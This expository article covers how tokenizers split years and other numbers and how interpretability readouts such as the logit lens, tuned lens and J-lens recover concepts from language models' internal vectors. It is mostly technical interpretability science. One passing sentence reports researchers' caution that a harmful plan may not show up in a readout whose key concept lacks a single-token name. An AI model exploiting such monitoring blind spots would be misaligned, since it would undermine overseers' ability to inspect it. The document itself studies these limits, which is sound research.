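# How language models represent years and other quantities that have no single token

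## How a year is split into tokens and held as a vector

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text will continue. A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The model reads and writes only these tokens. Frequent words usually have their own token, but in most recent models with a published tokenizer, a year such as 1987 does not. These models still put events in order, work out ages and choose between "was" and "will" according to the year in a sentence, so they must represent the year internally.

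Interpretability research tries to find out what a language model's internal states encode. Many of its tools describe a state by listing the tokens it promotes, so years, full dates and many counts cannot appear on the list if they have no single token. How models represent these quantities, and how else researchers might find them, depends first on where the tokenizer splits a number and what kind of object the network then holds.

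### From text to vectors

*TokEval* (Meister, 2026) defines tokenization as a map from a sequence of bytes or characters to a sequence of tokens from a finite vocabulary. Each vocabulary entry is a string with a whole-number ID, which the model uses to look up the token's vector (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, *TokSuite*, 2025). The usual way to build a vocabulary is byte pair encoding, which *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) describes. It starts from single characters, merges the two neighbours that occur together most often in a large body of text, adds the result to the vocabulary as a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a preset size. The tokenizer then splits new text by applying the same merges in the same order.

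Before any merging, most tokenizers also use a fixed rule to cut the text into chunks, for instance at spaces. Merges cannot cross these cuts, so "New York" cannot be one token in most vocabularies, however often it occurs. A similar rule about digits determines how years are split.

Each token position in the model has its own vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that researchers call the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Claude models, describes it as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. At the first layer the vector holds little more than the token's identity. Each later layer adds to it through attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform what is already at that position. GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, has 144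 attention heads and 12 MLPs (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023, *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*). The final vector is the sum of the token's initial vector and everything these components have added.

Information moves only forward through the text. If a tokenizer splits 1987 into 198 and 7, the vector at 198 cannot depend on the 7 that comes after it, so the vector at 7 is the first that can hold the whole written year.

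To predict the next token, the model multiplies the final vector by a fixed table of weights, the unembedding matrix. Write *h* for the vector and *w*ₜ for the row of the matrix that belongs to token *t*. The score of the token is then

score(*t*) = *w*ₜ · norm(*h*),

where norm is a rescaling step, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The matrix has one row for each vocabulary token and no others. So a model without a token for 1987 has no score for 1987 either. It writes the year in two steps, with probability P(198 | text) × P(7 | text, 198), and the two factors come from vectors at two different positions.

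Much of interpretability rests on the hypothesis that concepts correspond to directions in the space of these vectors. On this view, *h* is approximately a sum *a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + …, where each *v* is a fixed direction for one concept, each *a* is the strength with which that concept is present, and only a few of the *a*'s are nonzero at any one time. One could then measure how far *h* extends along the France direction to find out whether France is present, or add a multiple of that direction to put France there. Nothing in the architecture guarantees that vectors decompose this way. The hypothesis also doesn't specify how a year is represented. Each year could have its own direction, or all years could share a single direction along which the value increases from early years to late ones. A curve through several dimensions is also possible.

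Reading a vector in this way can show that information is available at some point in the network, but not whether the model uses it. In an intervention, researchers change the vector and record what happens to the output. Hanna and colleagues did both. They gave GPT-2 sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and looked at its predictions for the next two digits. For the reading, they multiplied the outputs of certain attention heads by the unembedding matrix (the logit lens) and found a high score for the last two digits of the start year, here 32. For the intervention, they fed the components they thought were responsible a version of the sentence whose start year ended in 01, and left the rest of the network unchanged. Without the intervention, the model put more probability on end years after the start year than on the others, by 81.7 percentage points. With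 it, the difference dropped to −36.6, so impossible end years became more likely than possible ones. This is good evidence that these components carry the start year to the output. The reading could work only because GPT-2 has a token for 32.

### Where tokenizers cut

GPT-2's tokenizer separates digits from letters and leaves everything else to the merging procedure, so a year has its own token if it was frequent enough in the tokenizer's training text. According to Hanna and colleagues, multiples of 100 and twentieth-century years are single tokens, whereas rarer years are split in two, such as 1732 into 17 and 32. Because 1700 is never split into 17 and 00 in ordinary text, the model could not have learned that continuation. Hanna and colleagues therefore excluded all single-token years from their experiment, along with the first and last usable year of each century, which left 768 of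 the 900 years from 1000 to 1899. GPT-3's tokenizer was similarly irregular, and Singh and Strouse give the example that 710 may have a token while 711 has none.

The tokenizer of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, known as cl100k, replaced this with a rule. It cuts every run of digits into groups of three from the left, and its vocabulary contains all 1,110 strings of one, two or three digits. Altıntaş and colleagues give the example of 1337, which becomes 133 and 7. *Getting the most out of your tokenizer for pre-training and domain adaptation* (2024) gives a reason for such a limit. Without any preliminary cutting, a common date such as 2022 can become one token, which shortens the sequence, but the model must then learn arithmetic for that token separately. The drawback of the limit is that no four-digit year, however common, can be a single token.

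Many current models group digits as cl100k does. The open model OLMo 2 took both its cutting rule and its vocabulary from cl100k, according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), and *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) shows that this splits 2002 into 200 and 2. GPT-4o and Llama 3 also group digits by three, and *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports the same for OpenAI's open-weight models. *Delta Tokenizer* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 and OLMo 3 cut text with the same pattern as Llama 3.1, although each has its own vocabulary. *LLM-as-Jev* (2026) ran identifiers from 1 to 1,000 through Phi-4's tokenizer and found that it also groups up to three digits.

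Other developers give every digit its own token. Altıntaş and colleagues list Qwen 3, Gemma 2, Phi-3, Aya and Mistral's Tekken tokenizer as using this scheme. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) uses a year as its example, splitting 2025 into 2, 0, 2, 5, and the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) shows that new models still use the scheme.

A model's family name therefore doesn't reliably indicate how it splits numbers. Llama 2 splits them into single digits and Llama 3 into groups of three, and Phi made the same change between Phi-3 and Phi-4. The first OLMo used only learned merges, and Claude 2.1 (2023) apparently did too, based on Singh and Strouse's inspection of its vocabulary. The only evidence for current Claude models is indirect. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, sent strings of digits to Anthropic's token-counting service, and the counts were consistent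 with groups of three and separate tokens for the spaces around them.

Developers choose among these schemes mainly with arithmetic in mind, and they have not agreed on one. Singh and Strouse inserted commas into long addition problems, which forces GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to group digits from the right, as people do when they write thousands. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 97.8%. Other separators in the same places worked about as well, so the position of the cuts seems to matter more than the familiarity of commas. Arcee's developers cite this result in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) as their reason for grouping from the right by default, which splits 1234567 into 1, 234 and 567. The year 1987 would then be split into 1 and 987. But *Number Cookbook* (2024) trained models of 0.9 billion parameters with one-, two- and three-digit tokens, and found that one-digit tokens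 gave the best results on addition and multiplication. Neither finding has much to do with dates, for which Altıntaş and colleagues remark that a division into thousands may be less natural than it is for mathematics.

Tokenizers can treat the space before a number differently from the space before a word. An English word's token usually includes the preceding space. Under the cutting rule in *Faster Superword Tokenization* (2026), which also groups digits by three from the left, the space before a number is a separate token, so "born in" is followed by a token for the space and then by the first digits. Some single-digit tokenizers also put an extra token before the number. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) counted four tokens for the number 100 in Mistral and Phi, three in Gemma and Qwen, and one in Llama 3.

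### Token anchors

A token anchor is a single vocabulary token that stands for a concept, so one can look up the concept through the token's vector. This vector is the token's row in the unembedding matrix, or a transformed version of it. The definition implies that the token's string must name the concept by itself and that the token must stand mainly for that concept.

Whether a concept has an anchor, meaning a token of its own, depends on the tokenizer. The year 1987 has one in GPT-2 but not in Llama 3. This doesn't show that GPT-2 represents the year and Llama 3 does not, because the vocabulary is fixed before the model learns anything. The vocabulary does have some bearing on what the model learns, though. Meister cites a causal estimate by Lesci and colleagues that a string with its own token can receive up to 17 times the probability it would receive as two tokens.

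With this definition we can distinguish four cases, which differ in how much a list of single tokens could reveal.

France is the easy case because the word has its own token in common vocabularies. If a vector encodes France, that token may well appear near the top of the list.

*Verbalizable Representations* introduced the J-lens, a method that produces lists of tokens. In its basic form, the J-lens covers only concepts that have a single token, which the paper describes as one of the method's shortcomings. "Black hole" has two tokens, so it can't appear in a list as one entry. An informed reader can still infer it when "black" appears next to "star" and "gravity", because few other concepts fit that context.

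A year that a model splits into single digits or groups of digits also has no single token, but its first piece is much less informative, because many years begin with the same piece and the surrounding words seldom make clear which year is meant. If the list contains "war" and "19", it could refer to either world war or to many smaller wars.

In the last case, the quantity does not appear in the prompt. For example, answering "Was Mozart alive in 1760?" requires his birth year, 1756, which the question does not state. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* mentions another such quantity, the length of a line of text in characters, which models encode as part of routine processing. A model may use this length without ever writing the number, so neither the input nor the output contains any part of it, and there is no obvious digit position at which to look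 for it.

The current year may also be a quantity of this kind. Van Adrichem and colleagues gave models the words "In [year] there" and compared the probability of "was" and "were" with that of "is", "are" and "will". They took the first year for which the present and future verbs were more probable than the past ones as the model's implicit present. Across 13 models that had not been instruction-tuned, the implicit present was on average 0.85 years from the end of the training data. The result does not require a model to store the current year and compare other years with it. In the training text of OLMo 2, counts of how often each year occurs with each tense follow nearly the same pattern, so the model may have learned only an association between years and tenses.

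### What the pieces of 1987 give away

Suppose a vector encodes the year 1987, but a list of tokens shows us only the year's first token. If that token has *k* digits, 10⁴⁻ᵏ four-digit years start with it. If the year is split into 19 and 87, there are 100 candidates, from 1900 to 1999. If it is split into 198 and 7, there are 10. If every digit is its own token, the first token is 1 and there are 1,000 candidates.

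| How 1987 comes out | Years with the same first piece | Where the scheme occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 1 | GPT-2, for twentieth-century years |
| 19, 87 | 100 | GPT-2, for rarer years such as 1732 (for 1987 itself only an illustration) |
| 198, 7 | 10 | GPT-4o, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and 3, GLM-5.2, Phi-4 |
| 1, 987 | 1,000 | Arcee Trinity Large |
| 1, 9, 8, 7 | 1,000 | Qwen 3, Gemma 2, Phi-3, LLM-jp-4, Salamandra |

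Splitting a year into groups of three digits from the left happens to be useful, because the first token of 1987 is then 198, which gives the decade, and that is enough for some questions. Splitting from the right gives 1 and 987, so nearly all the information about the year is in the second token.

These counts understate the ambiguity because they assume that the piece begins a four-digit year. In a model that groups digits by three, 198 can also be a complete number, such as the price of a train ticket or the number of pages in a book, or the beginning of 19834 written without a comma. A 19 can be someone's age, and a single 7 can be almost anything. All the uses of a piece share one token and therefore one row of the unembedding matrix, which training has adjusted to serve all of them. A high score for 198 is therefore weak evidence that the vector encodes a year at all, let alone a particular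 one.

A given year is also not always split into the same pieces, because people write it in different ways, such as "nineteen eighty-seven" or "'87", and put it inside dates. Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao (2025), in *Date Fragments*, tested models on 21 date formats and recorded how various tokenizers split 27 October 1606 when written as 10271606. Llama 3 and GPT-4o split it into 102, 716 and 06, so the middle piece joins the last digit of the day to the first two digits of the year. By the same rule, 1606 alone becomes 160 and 6, so the two ways of writing the year share no tokens. A model's ability to treat them as the same year must therefore arise inside the network, where later layers recombine the pieces.

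How far such cuts harm a model is harder to say. Bhatia and colleagues score the damage with a fragmentation ratio,

*F* = 0.10*s* + 0.10*d* + 0.05(*N* − *N*_b) + 0.30*θ*.

Here *s* is 1 if the tokenizer splits the day, month or year and 0 otherwise, *d* is 1 if it loses the separators between them, *N* − *N*_b is the number of tokens beyond those of an ideal division, and *θ* measures how far the pieces differ from the ideal ones. They report that heavier fragmentation is associated with accuracy losses of up to 10 points on unusual dates. But the weights in the formula are a matter of choice, and the comparison between model families is inconclusive. Qwen's single digits have a fragmentation ratio of 0.55, compared with 0.29 for Llama 3's groups of three, yet Qwen2.5 7B averaged 57% on their date tasks and Llama 3.1 8B averaged 50%. Their ratio for OLMo, 0.15, is based on two-digit pieces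 such as 20 and 25. However, their accuracy results are for OLMo 2, which groups digits by three, as its own report and van Adrichem and colleagues indicate. The strong score of OLMo 2 7B, 65%, is therefore not evidence that mild fragmentation helps. Models evidently can work with years that their tokenizers have split badly, and differences in training may well matter more than differences in tokenization.

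## Why readouts that name one token at a time miss years

Models can work with a year that their tokenizers have split into pieces, so some vector in the network should depend on the whole year and not just on one piece. A model converts its final vector into a score for every token. An obvious way to look for the year vector is to apply the same conversion, or an adjusted version of it, to vectors from earlier layers and treat the highest-scoring tokens as a description of what each vector encodes. The logit lens, the tuned lens and the J-lens all work this way. They differ in how they account for the layers between the chosen vector and the final one, but none can return anything that is not a token in the vocabulary.

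### From the logit lens to the J-lens

Write *h* for the vector at some intermediate layer and *z* for the final vector at the same position. Since every layer adds to the residual stream,

*z* = *h* + *u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ,

where the *u*'s are the contributions of the remaining layers. The model computes the score of token *t* from *z*, as *w*ₜ · norm(*z*). The logit lens leaves out the later contributions:

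logit-lens score(*t*) = *w*ₜ · norm(*h*).

This calculation gives the prediction the model would make if its remaining layers did nothing. Hanna and colleagues applied it to individual attention heads when they found the "32" from the year 1732 in GPT-2.

The approximation is reasonable in late layers, because the layers after them add little. It gets worse in earlier layers, because the direction that represents a concept in a middle layer may differ from the one the unembedding matrix uses for its name. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a question whose answer is "red", which the model can reach only by first identifying Mars. In the upper layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the logit lens returned Mars and then red. Before about 58% of the way through the network, it returned fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

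The tuned lens corrects the mismatch by fitting a linear map (plus a constant) for each layer, so that the readout agrees as closely as possible with the model's final prediction. It is the best of these methods at predicting the output, but this makes it less useful for finding intermediate steps. On the Mars question it returned "red" from 38% of the depth onward, with Mars only at lower ranks. If we asked a model whether Mozart was alive in 1760, a tuned lens would presumably return "yes" or "no" early rather than any part of his birth year, 1756.

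The J-lens also uses one linear map per layer, but obtains it from the model's derivatives instead of fitting it to the output. Suppose we change the intermediate vector at position *i* by a small amount δ. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final vector at position *i* and, through attention, at every later position *j*. For small δ,

change in *z*(*j*) ≈ [∂*z*(*j*)/∂*h*(*i*)] δ.

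The expression in brackets is the Jacobian, a square table of derivatives that measure how each component of the final vector changes with each component of the intermediate one.

This table depends on the text. A vector that encodes France could make the model say "Paris" in one text and "French" in another. To isolate what the vector disposes the model to say in general, Gurnee and colleagues average over positions and over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, drawn from text similar to the training data:

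*J* = average of ∂*z*(*j*)/∂*h*(*i*) over all texts and all positions *j* ≥ *i*.

Each layer has its own *J*, and the readout is

J-lens score(*t*) = *w*ₜ · norm(*J h*).

If *J* is the identity matrix, the J-lens reduces to the logit lens. Apart from the rescaling step, the J-lens score is the inner product of *h* with a fixed vector *v*ₜ = *J*ᵀ*w*ₜ. Each layer therefore has exactly one J-lens vector per vocabulary token, and a concept with no single token has no J-lens vector of its own.

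The comparison of the three lenses used six sets of prompts that require the model to compute a known concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. The J-lens ranked these concepts higher than the other lenses on all six sets, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two of them. Averaging the J-lens over as few as ten sequences was enough to beat both other lenses. All the concepts were single-token words, so we can't tell from this comparison how any of the lenses would do on a year.

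On GPT-2, the logit lens predicted text better than the J-lens in an informal test with 60 prompts. The J-lens ranked the model's own next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers examined in GPT-2 small, and at all but one of 23 layers in GPT-2 medium. Averaging over 150 sequences instead of 30 didn't change the result for the small model, and the J-lens also did worse on tokens up to five positions ahead. The next-token result is to be expected, since Gurnee and colleagues found that the J-lens also predicts the next token less well than the logit lens through most of Claude's network. They consider this an advantage, because the directions that best predict the output are not the ones that best reveal the steps towards it. The result for later tokens is harder to dismiss, because the J-lens is supposed to reflect what the model may say later. Still, predicting text is a different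 task from recovering an intermediate concept, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. So the test casts doubt on how far the J-lens generalises to small models, but doesn't contradict the results on Claude. The choice of lens may matter less for years in GPT-2, since the model's two-digit tokens can serve as anchors.

### Swapping one concept for another

A high score shows that a vector points partly in the direction of *v*ₜ. To find out whether the model uses that direction, Gurnee and colleagues exchange one concept for another and look at the answer. One of their prompts asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" never appears, but it ranks high in the J-lens readout at intermediate layers. We can write the vector as

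*h* = *a* · *v*(spider) + *b* · *v*(ant) + *r*,

where *a* and *b* are the amounts of the two J-lens vectors in *h*, and *r* is the remainder, which is perpendicular to both. The swap exchanges the amounts and leaves the remainder alone:

*h*′ = *b* · *v*(spider) + *a* · *v*(ant) + *r*.

Making this change at every token position changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions of this kind, with replacements chosen at random from the same category, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 gave the answer that fit the replacement in 70% of trials, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 did so in 54%.

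When a swap fails, the arithmetic of the method matters. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

*h*′ − *h* = (*a* − *b*) · (*v*(ant) − *v*(spider)).

The swap is therefore only as large as the difference between the two amounts. If neither concept is noticeably present along its J-lens vector, the swap leaves *h* almost unchanged, and we would expect the same answer even if the model represents the concept in another form.

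### What a readout would need in order to find 1987

A vocabulary readout can find a concept only if the concept has its own token, the model tends to output that token when it represents the concept, and the token's direction matches the representation the model computes with. France seems to meet all three conditions. A year such as 1987 has no single token in most current models, and whether it meets the other two conditions is doubtful.

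1987 has no token of its own, so it has no J-lens vector and won't appear in the list of scored tokens, however far down we look. The missing vector is also hard to construct. The natural candidate is the derivative of the probability that the model writes 1987, but the model writes the year in two steps, first 198 and then 7. The probability of the 7 depends on the text with 198 already added, so we can't obtain it from the vectors of the original text alone. Long words have the same problem. Gurnee and colleagues found that "photosynthesis" appeared in J-lens readouts as "phot" and "blackmail" as "black", and that averaging the scores of all the tokens in a word did not help. They also propose extensions of the lens to words and phrases with several tokens.

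In a model that gives every digit its own token, a readout can at best represent 1987 as a list that contains 1, 9, 8 and 7. The list ranks these tokens by score, not by their place in the number, so it fits 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orderings. If we assume the number is a year between 1000 and 1999, six plausible years remain: 1789, 1798, 1879, 1897, 1978 and 1987. This is an inference from how the method works, not an experimental result, and it assumes we already know the four digits belong to one number.

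Repeated digits add to the ambiguity, because a token can occur only once in a list. For 1999 the list would contain 1 and 9, which fits 14 four-digit numbers. For 1988 it would contain 1, 9 and 8, which fits 36. If the text mentions both 1939 and 1945, the list would mix their digits. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge a general form of this problem. A readout that contains "spider", "legs" and "eight" indicates that these concepts are present, but not how the model relates them.

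The scores are unlikely to show the order of a year's digits, because *J* adds up effects on the next token and on much later tokens without distinguishing between them. Following the readout while the model writes the year would show first the 1, then the 9, and so on, but at that stage the lens is only predicting text that we could read directly.

Years are easier to recover from a model that groups digits by three. If the readout lists both 198 and 7, and we know that they form a year, the year must be 1987, because the three-digit piece has to come first. However, both pieces must be on the list at the same time, and there is no reason for 7 to rank high before the model has written 198.

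How likely the later pieces are to appear depends on how far ahead the J-lens reaches. The average includes all later positions, so one might expect it to find a year that the model will mention only several sentences later. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, examined this on Qwen3-8B. They first ask what the average Jacobian estimates. Let *y* be the average of the final vectors at the current position and all later ones. The linear map that best predicts *y* from *h*, in the sense of least squares, is Cov(*y*, *h*) · Cov(*h*)⁻¹, where Cov stands for covariance. If the intermediate vectors follow a normal distribution, a theorem by Charles Stein implies that the average Jacobian equals this map exactly:

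average of ∂*y*/∂*h* = Cov(*y*, *h*) · Cov(*h*)⁻¹.

On this view, the J-lens gives a linear estimate of the model's average future output. The estimate is inexact because real vectors are not normally distributed and the later layers are not linear. Yan and colleagues report that the errors from both causes grow with the distance to the final layer, which may be why the readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the network. Their figure for the total error is less convincing, because it adds a squared error in the output to a squared error in the matrix, which have different units.

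Yan and colleagues then measured the squared size of the Jacobian for every pair of positions. A small fraction of the pairs accounted for most of the total. Many of these lie on or near the diagonal, where the vector affects the output at its own position or just after it, a pattern they call the short horizon. Others involve a few special positions that affect many later ones or are affected by many earlier ones. The two patterns are difficult to separate. With the full lens, known intermediate concepts appeared in 18.7 combinations of layer and position on average. A lens built only from the diagonal gave 17.1, and one built without it gave 15.0. Using only the strongest 20% of pairs raised the figure to 22.1, so the remaining pairs seem to contribute mainly noise. The researchers describe the work as unfinished.

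If the short horizon holds more generally, years will be hard to read with the lens. Just before the model writes 1987, the lens should rank the first piece of the year above the rest. Qwen 3 splits numbers into single digits, so in Qwen3-8B this piece is 1, which is the first digit of more than half of all years up to the present. If the model uses the year now but will write it much later or never, the lens may not rank any of its pieces highly. The measure that Yan and colleagues use would hide this problem, because it counts a concept as found when any one of its tokens is among the top ten, so a single 1 would be enough to count 1987 as found.

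Even when the right piece is on the list, it might not match what the model computes with. The one J-lens vector for 198 reflects the average disposition to write 198 in any context, and it may be of little use for comparing dates. A model that compares dates may instead represent all years along one direction *d*, so that *h* = *r* + *y* · *d* for the year *y*. The inner product of *h* with any token's vector is then a constant plus a multiple of *y*, so it rises or falls steadily with the year, and no token's score peaks at 1987. Someone who knew *d* could easily read the year from *h*, but a list of tokens would not show it.

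### Numbers that do have tokens

We can study the other conditions separately with smaller numbers, because a missing token can't explain why a readout misses them. Gurnee and colleagues projected certain features of a Claude model onto tokens for all numbers from 000 to 999, so these numbers evidently have their own tokens, as Desyatirikov's token counts also suggest. Their results on these numbers are mixed.

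The least favourable result comes from an experiment on whether a single J-lens vector can serve many purposes. The experiment used prompts about different properties of the same item, such as the capital, language and continent of France, and tested whether all the answers changed accordingly when the J-lens vector for France was replaced with the one for China. It covered countries, months, animals and number words. Each category had four kinds of question and four items, which gives 12 ordered pairs of items per question and 192 trials in total. After the swap, the model's top-ranked answer was the correct one for the new item in 76 trials. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101.

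Swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials for countries, in some trials for months and rarely for animals. For number words, none of the 48 swaps succeeded at normal strength. In most failed trials across the categories, the model still gave the correct answer for the original item, although the new answer had often moved up the ranking.

The failures were concentrated in items whose J-lens vector was only weakly present before the swap. This is expected from the swap formula, which exchanges little when little of the original concept is present. Gurnee and colleagues measure this presence by workspace loading, the cosine similarity between the residual stream and the vector. It was highest for countries and lowest for number words.

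Gurnee and colleagues offer two explanations for why the amount is small for numbers. The model may compute with small integers outside the workspace, their name for the set of representations that the J-lens covers. Or it may represent them in the workspace, but in directions that do not line up with the vectors of the number tokens, which they regard as an instance of the method's restriction to the vocabulary. The experiment can't distinguish between the two, since either would produce low loading and failed swaps. Under the second explanation, having a token is not enough for the J-lens to detect a number. If the direction for "three" does not match the model's working representation of three, there is little reason to expect a better match between "198" and the 1980s.

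The J-lens can, by contrast, return numbers that a model computes. Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the problem (4 + 17) * 2 + 7, which it solved correctly without writing any steps. The J-lens returned 21, 42 and 49, in the order the calculation requires. The 21 reached the top of the list about 71% of the way through the network, the 42 about eight percentage points later, and the 49 only in the final layers.

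They checked this sequence with a method that does not depend on tokens. They averaged the residual stream over many prompts in which the first sum had some other value, subtracted the average over prompts in which it was 21, and added the difference to the vector at a single layer. Adding it at around 71% of the model's depth changed the answer as predicted, while adding it in earlier or later layers had no effect. The same intervention on 42 worked at around 79%, and on 49 only in the last few layers. The J-lens had therefore located the steps correctly, at least for this problem.

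Swapping intermediate values confirmed that later steps use them. On Sonnet 4.5, replacing 21 with 63 made the model much more likely to answer 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. Replacing 42 with 63 instead favoured 70, which is 63 + 7. The effect of 63 depended on which value it replaced, as expected if the model calculates with the new value rather than just repeating it.

The same problem also shows the lens's limits. Swapping the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect, and Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the first addition happens outside the part of the model's activity that the J-lens covers. Whether the lens showed an operation also depended partly on whether English has a short word for it. The 2 never appeared by itself. The model seems to have combined it with the multiplication sign into a single operation, which the lens showed as "doubled", and replacing "doubled" with "tripled" changed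 the answer to 70. The researchers suspect that the model partly combined the final plus sign and the 7 in the same way, but "adding 7" has no single token, so the lens could not name the result.

These findings make it less plausible that the number words failed simply because they were numbers. The number words in the swap experiment were given in the prompt, like the 4 and the 17, whereas the model had to work out 21 and 42 and pass them on to a later step. That difference may matter more than whether a word is a number, though the comparison is between separate experiments and the arithmetic results come from very few problems. A year can be given in the prompt or calculated, for example by adding an age to a year of birth. But if a calculation came to 1987, no single entry could show it.

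The J-lens can sometimes also find the number of characters in a line of text. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to count the characters in each line silently, the readout at the end of a 40-character line contained "lines" and "length" in early layers and "forty" in intermediate ones. It also included nearby values such as 39, 41 and 43. The readouts are not precise in general. On Opus 4.5, between 14% and 56% of top-ranked numbers matched the true length, depending on the wording of the instruction. Without an instruction to count, the target number almost never appeared.

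### What a blank readout can mean

A model can keep track of line length without being told to. If the lines in a prompt are roughly equal in length, a model continuing the text will break its own lines at about the same column, so it must somehow represent the length of the current line. Gurnee and colleagues used this behavior to compare three tasks on the same eleven passages. The model had to continue the passage with suitable line breaks, state the number of characters in a line, or give the first letter of that number when spelled out. It did all three correctly on nearly every trial.

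In the example described in detail, the readout contained no numbers while the model was continuing the passage. When asked for the length, the model answered 46, and numbers appeared in the readout at twenty positions. When asked for the first letter of that number, it answered F, and numbers appeared at even more positions, although the model never wrote one. Replacing the vectors for 40 to 49 with those for 60 to 69 changed the stated length to 65 and the first letter to S, but the model still broke its lines in the same place. The other passages showed the same pattern.

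A missing token cannot explain why the numbers were absent in the line-breaking task, because the same number appeared in the same text as soon as the question required it. The model must have used the length in a form that the number tokens do not capture, and there is direct evidence about that form's geometry. The unchanged line breaks are weaker evidence than they seem, because the swap probably changed little if the number vectors were hardly present during the task.

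A similar experiment with languages avoids this problem because the readout contained something to swap. When the model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the readout whatever the task was. Replacing it with "French" changed the model's answer when Gurnee and colleagues asked for the language of the passage or for a famous author who wrote in it. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, so it evidently did not rely on the swapped representation to continue the text. The results were consistent across the eight passages they tested. They conclude that routine processing can bypass the representations that the J-lens finds, while explicit reports and unfamiliar combinations of steps depend on them.

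Much of what models do with years could be routine in this sense. In another test, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage that called for a verb in the past tense. The model chose the tense correctly when predicting the next word, but "past" did not appear in the readout. The word did appear when they asked the model when the events took place. Choosing between "was" and "will" after a year, which van Adrichem and colleagues used to find a model's implicit present, is a closely related task. A model would therefore probably be able to choose the right tense for 1987 without the year or the word "past" appearing in a J-lens readout, though this has not been shown.

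A blank readout for a year therefore has at least two possible explanations. The year may have no token, or none whose direction matches the way the model represents the year. Or the model may be using the year in a computation that the lens does not cover. The second explanation is plausible because the J-lens covers only a small part of the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues found that about 25 J-lens vectors are typically active at a position in the middle layers, and that together they account for less than 10% of the variation in the residual stream.

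They suspect that some of their swaps failed because the readout is restricted to single tokens. Some abstract concepts may be spread over many tokens even if the model represents them as a single direction. They also warn that a harmful plan might not show up clearly in a readout if its central concept has no single-token name.

Language models probably have directions for some values that have no single token. Suppose a model that splits numbers into single digits reaches twenty-two partway through a calculation. Several later steps may need the result in different contexts, so it would be efficient for the model to store it in one consistent direction that all of them can read. That direction would be useful even though twenty-two, unlike seven, has no single token. This argument doesn't prove that any model has such directions, and it applies to 1987 only if the model treats the year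 as a single value that many computations share.

For line lengths, the researchers could rule out a missing token by asking the model for the number, which then appeared in the readout. This check is of little use for years. If the year is 1987 and we ask a model that groups digits by three for it, 198 will appear in the readout because the model is about to write it. This would happen whether the model represents 1987 as a single direction, as a position on a scale of years, or only as a decade and a separate final digit.

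## Readouts that can name something longer than one token

To find a year in an internal vector, a readout must return 1987 as a single answer and distinguish it from 1986. Several methods can return words, names and phrases longer than one token. Some compute a vector for each candidate phrase and compare it with the vector under study, while others have a language model describe that vector in free text. These methods work best if a model that receives a word in pieces eventually forms one vector for the whole word.

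### How a model puts split words back together

Studies of factual recall gave early signs of this. They found that a model's information about a name such as "Space Needle" collects in the vector at the name's last token. The earlier tokens usually aren't enough to identify the name, since "Space" could also begin "Space Jam" or "Space Station".

Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, studied what else happens at that last token. For every layer of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, they trained linear probes, which are linear functions fitted on labelled examples, to identify from a single vector the token at its own position, each of the three before it, and the one after it. At the last token of a well-known name, the probes' accuracy on the current and preceding tokens dropped sharply within the early layers. In "Star Wars",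 the vector at "Wars" seems to lose information about the two separate tokens as the model forms a representation of the film. The same drop occurred at the end of ordinary split words, such as "northeastern", which Llama 2 receives as "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". Other tokens showed no such drop.

This erasure is indirect evidence, because it shows that the pieces become hard to read but not what replaces them. Feucht and colleagues also tried to use it to list the units that each model treats as words. They scored every sequence of tokens by how much the probes' confidence in the correct tokens fell between layers 1 and 9, minus any fall for tokens outside the sequence. In 500 Wikipedia articles, this yielded about 1,800 sequences for Llama 2 and about 900 for Llama 3. Split words or names made up 44.9% of the Llama 2 sequences but only 5% of the Llama 3 ones. For both models, the method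 missed nearly all the split words in the articles, so a low score for a particular year would be weak evidence that the model does not treat it as a unit. The study covered words and names that the models know, and did not test numbers separately.

Another early paper, *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan et al., 2024), is about an "inner lexicon", a set of word-level representations that a model builds from smaller tokens. In 2026, a test of one of the readout methods gave more direct evidence that models rejoin words split across tokens.

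When the model writes a long word, it has to convert in the other direction, from the word to its tokens. Feucht and colleagues mention earlier work on late-layer neurons that seem to do this. For instance, one responds to "st" and promotes "rag" on the way to "straggler". The vector that represents a word may therefore differ from the vector that makes the model write the word's first token. This could be one reason the J-lens returned only "phot" for photosynthesis.

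### Template Lens and Oracle Lens

In an appendix to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues build vectors for longer words from examples instead of derivatives. Their Template Lens starts from a list of roughly 12,700 common words. For each word, Claude writes short passages that stop just before the word would naturally appear and that never use it. The model under study reads the passages, and the researchers average its vectors at the final position. If μ(*w*) is this average for the word *w*, the word's template is

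*t*(*w*) = (Σ + λ*I*)⁻¹ (μ(*w*) − μ),

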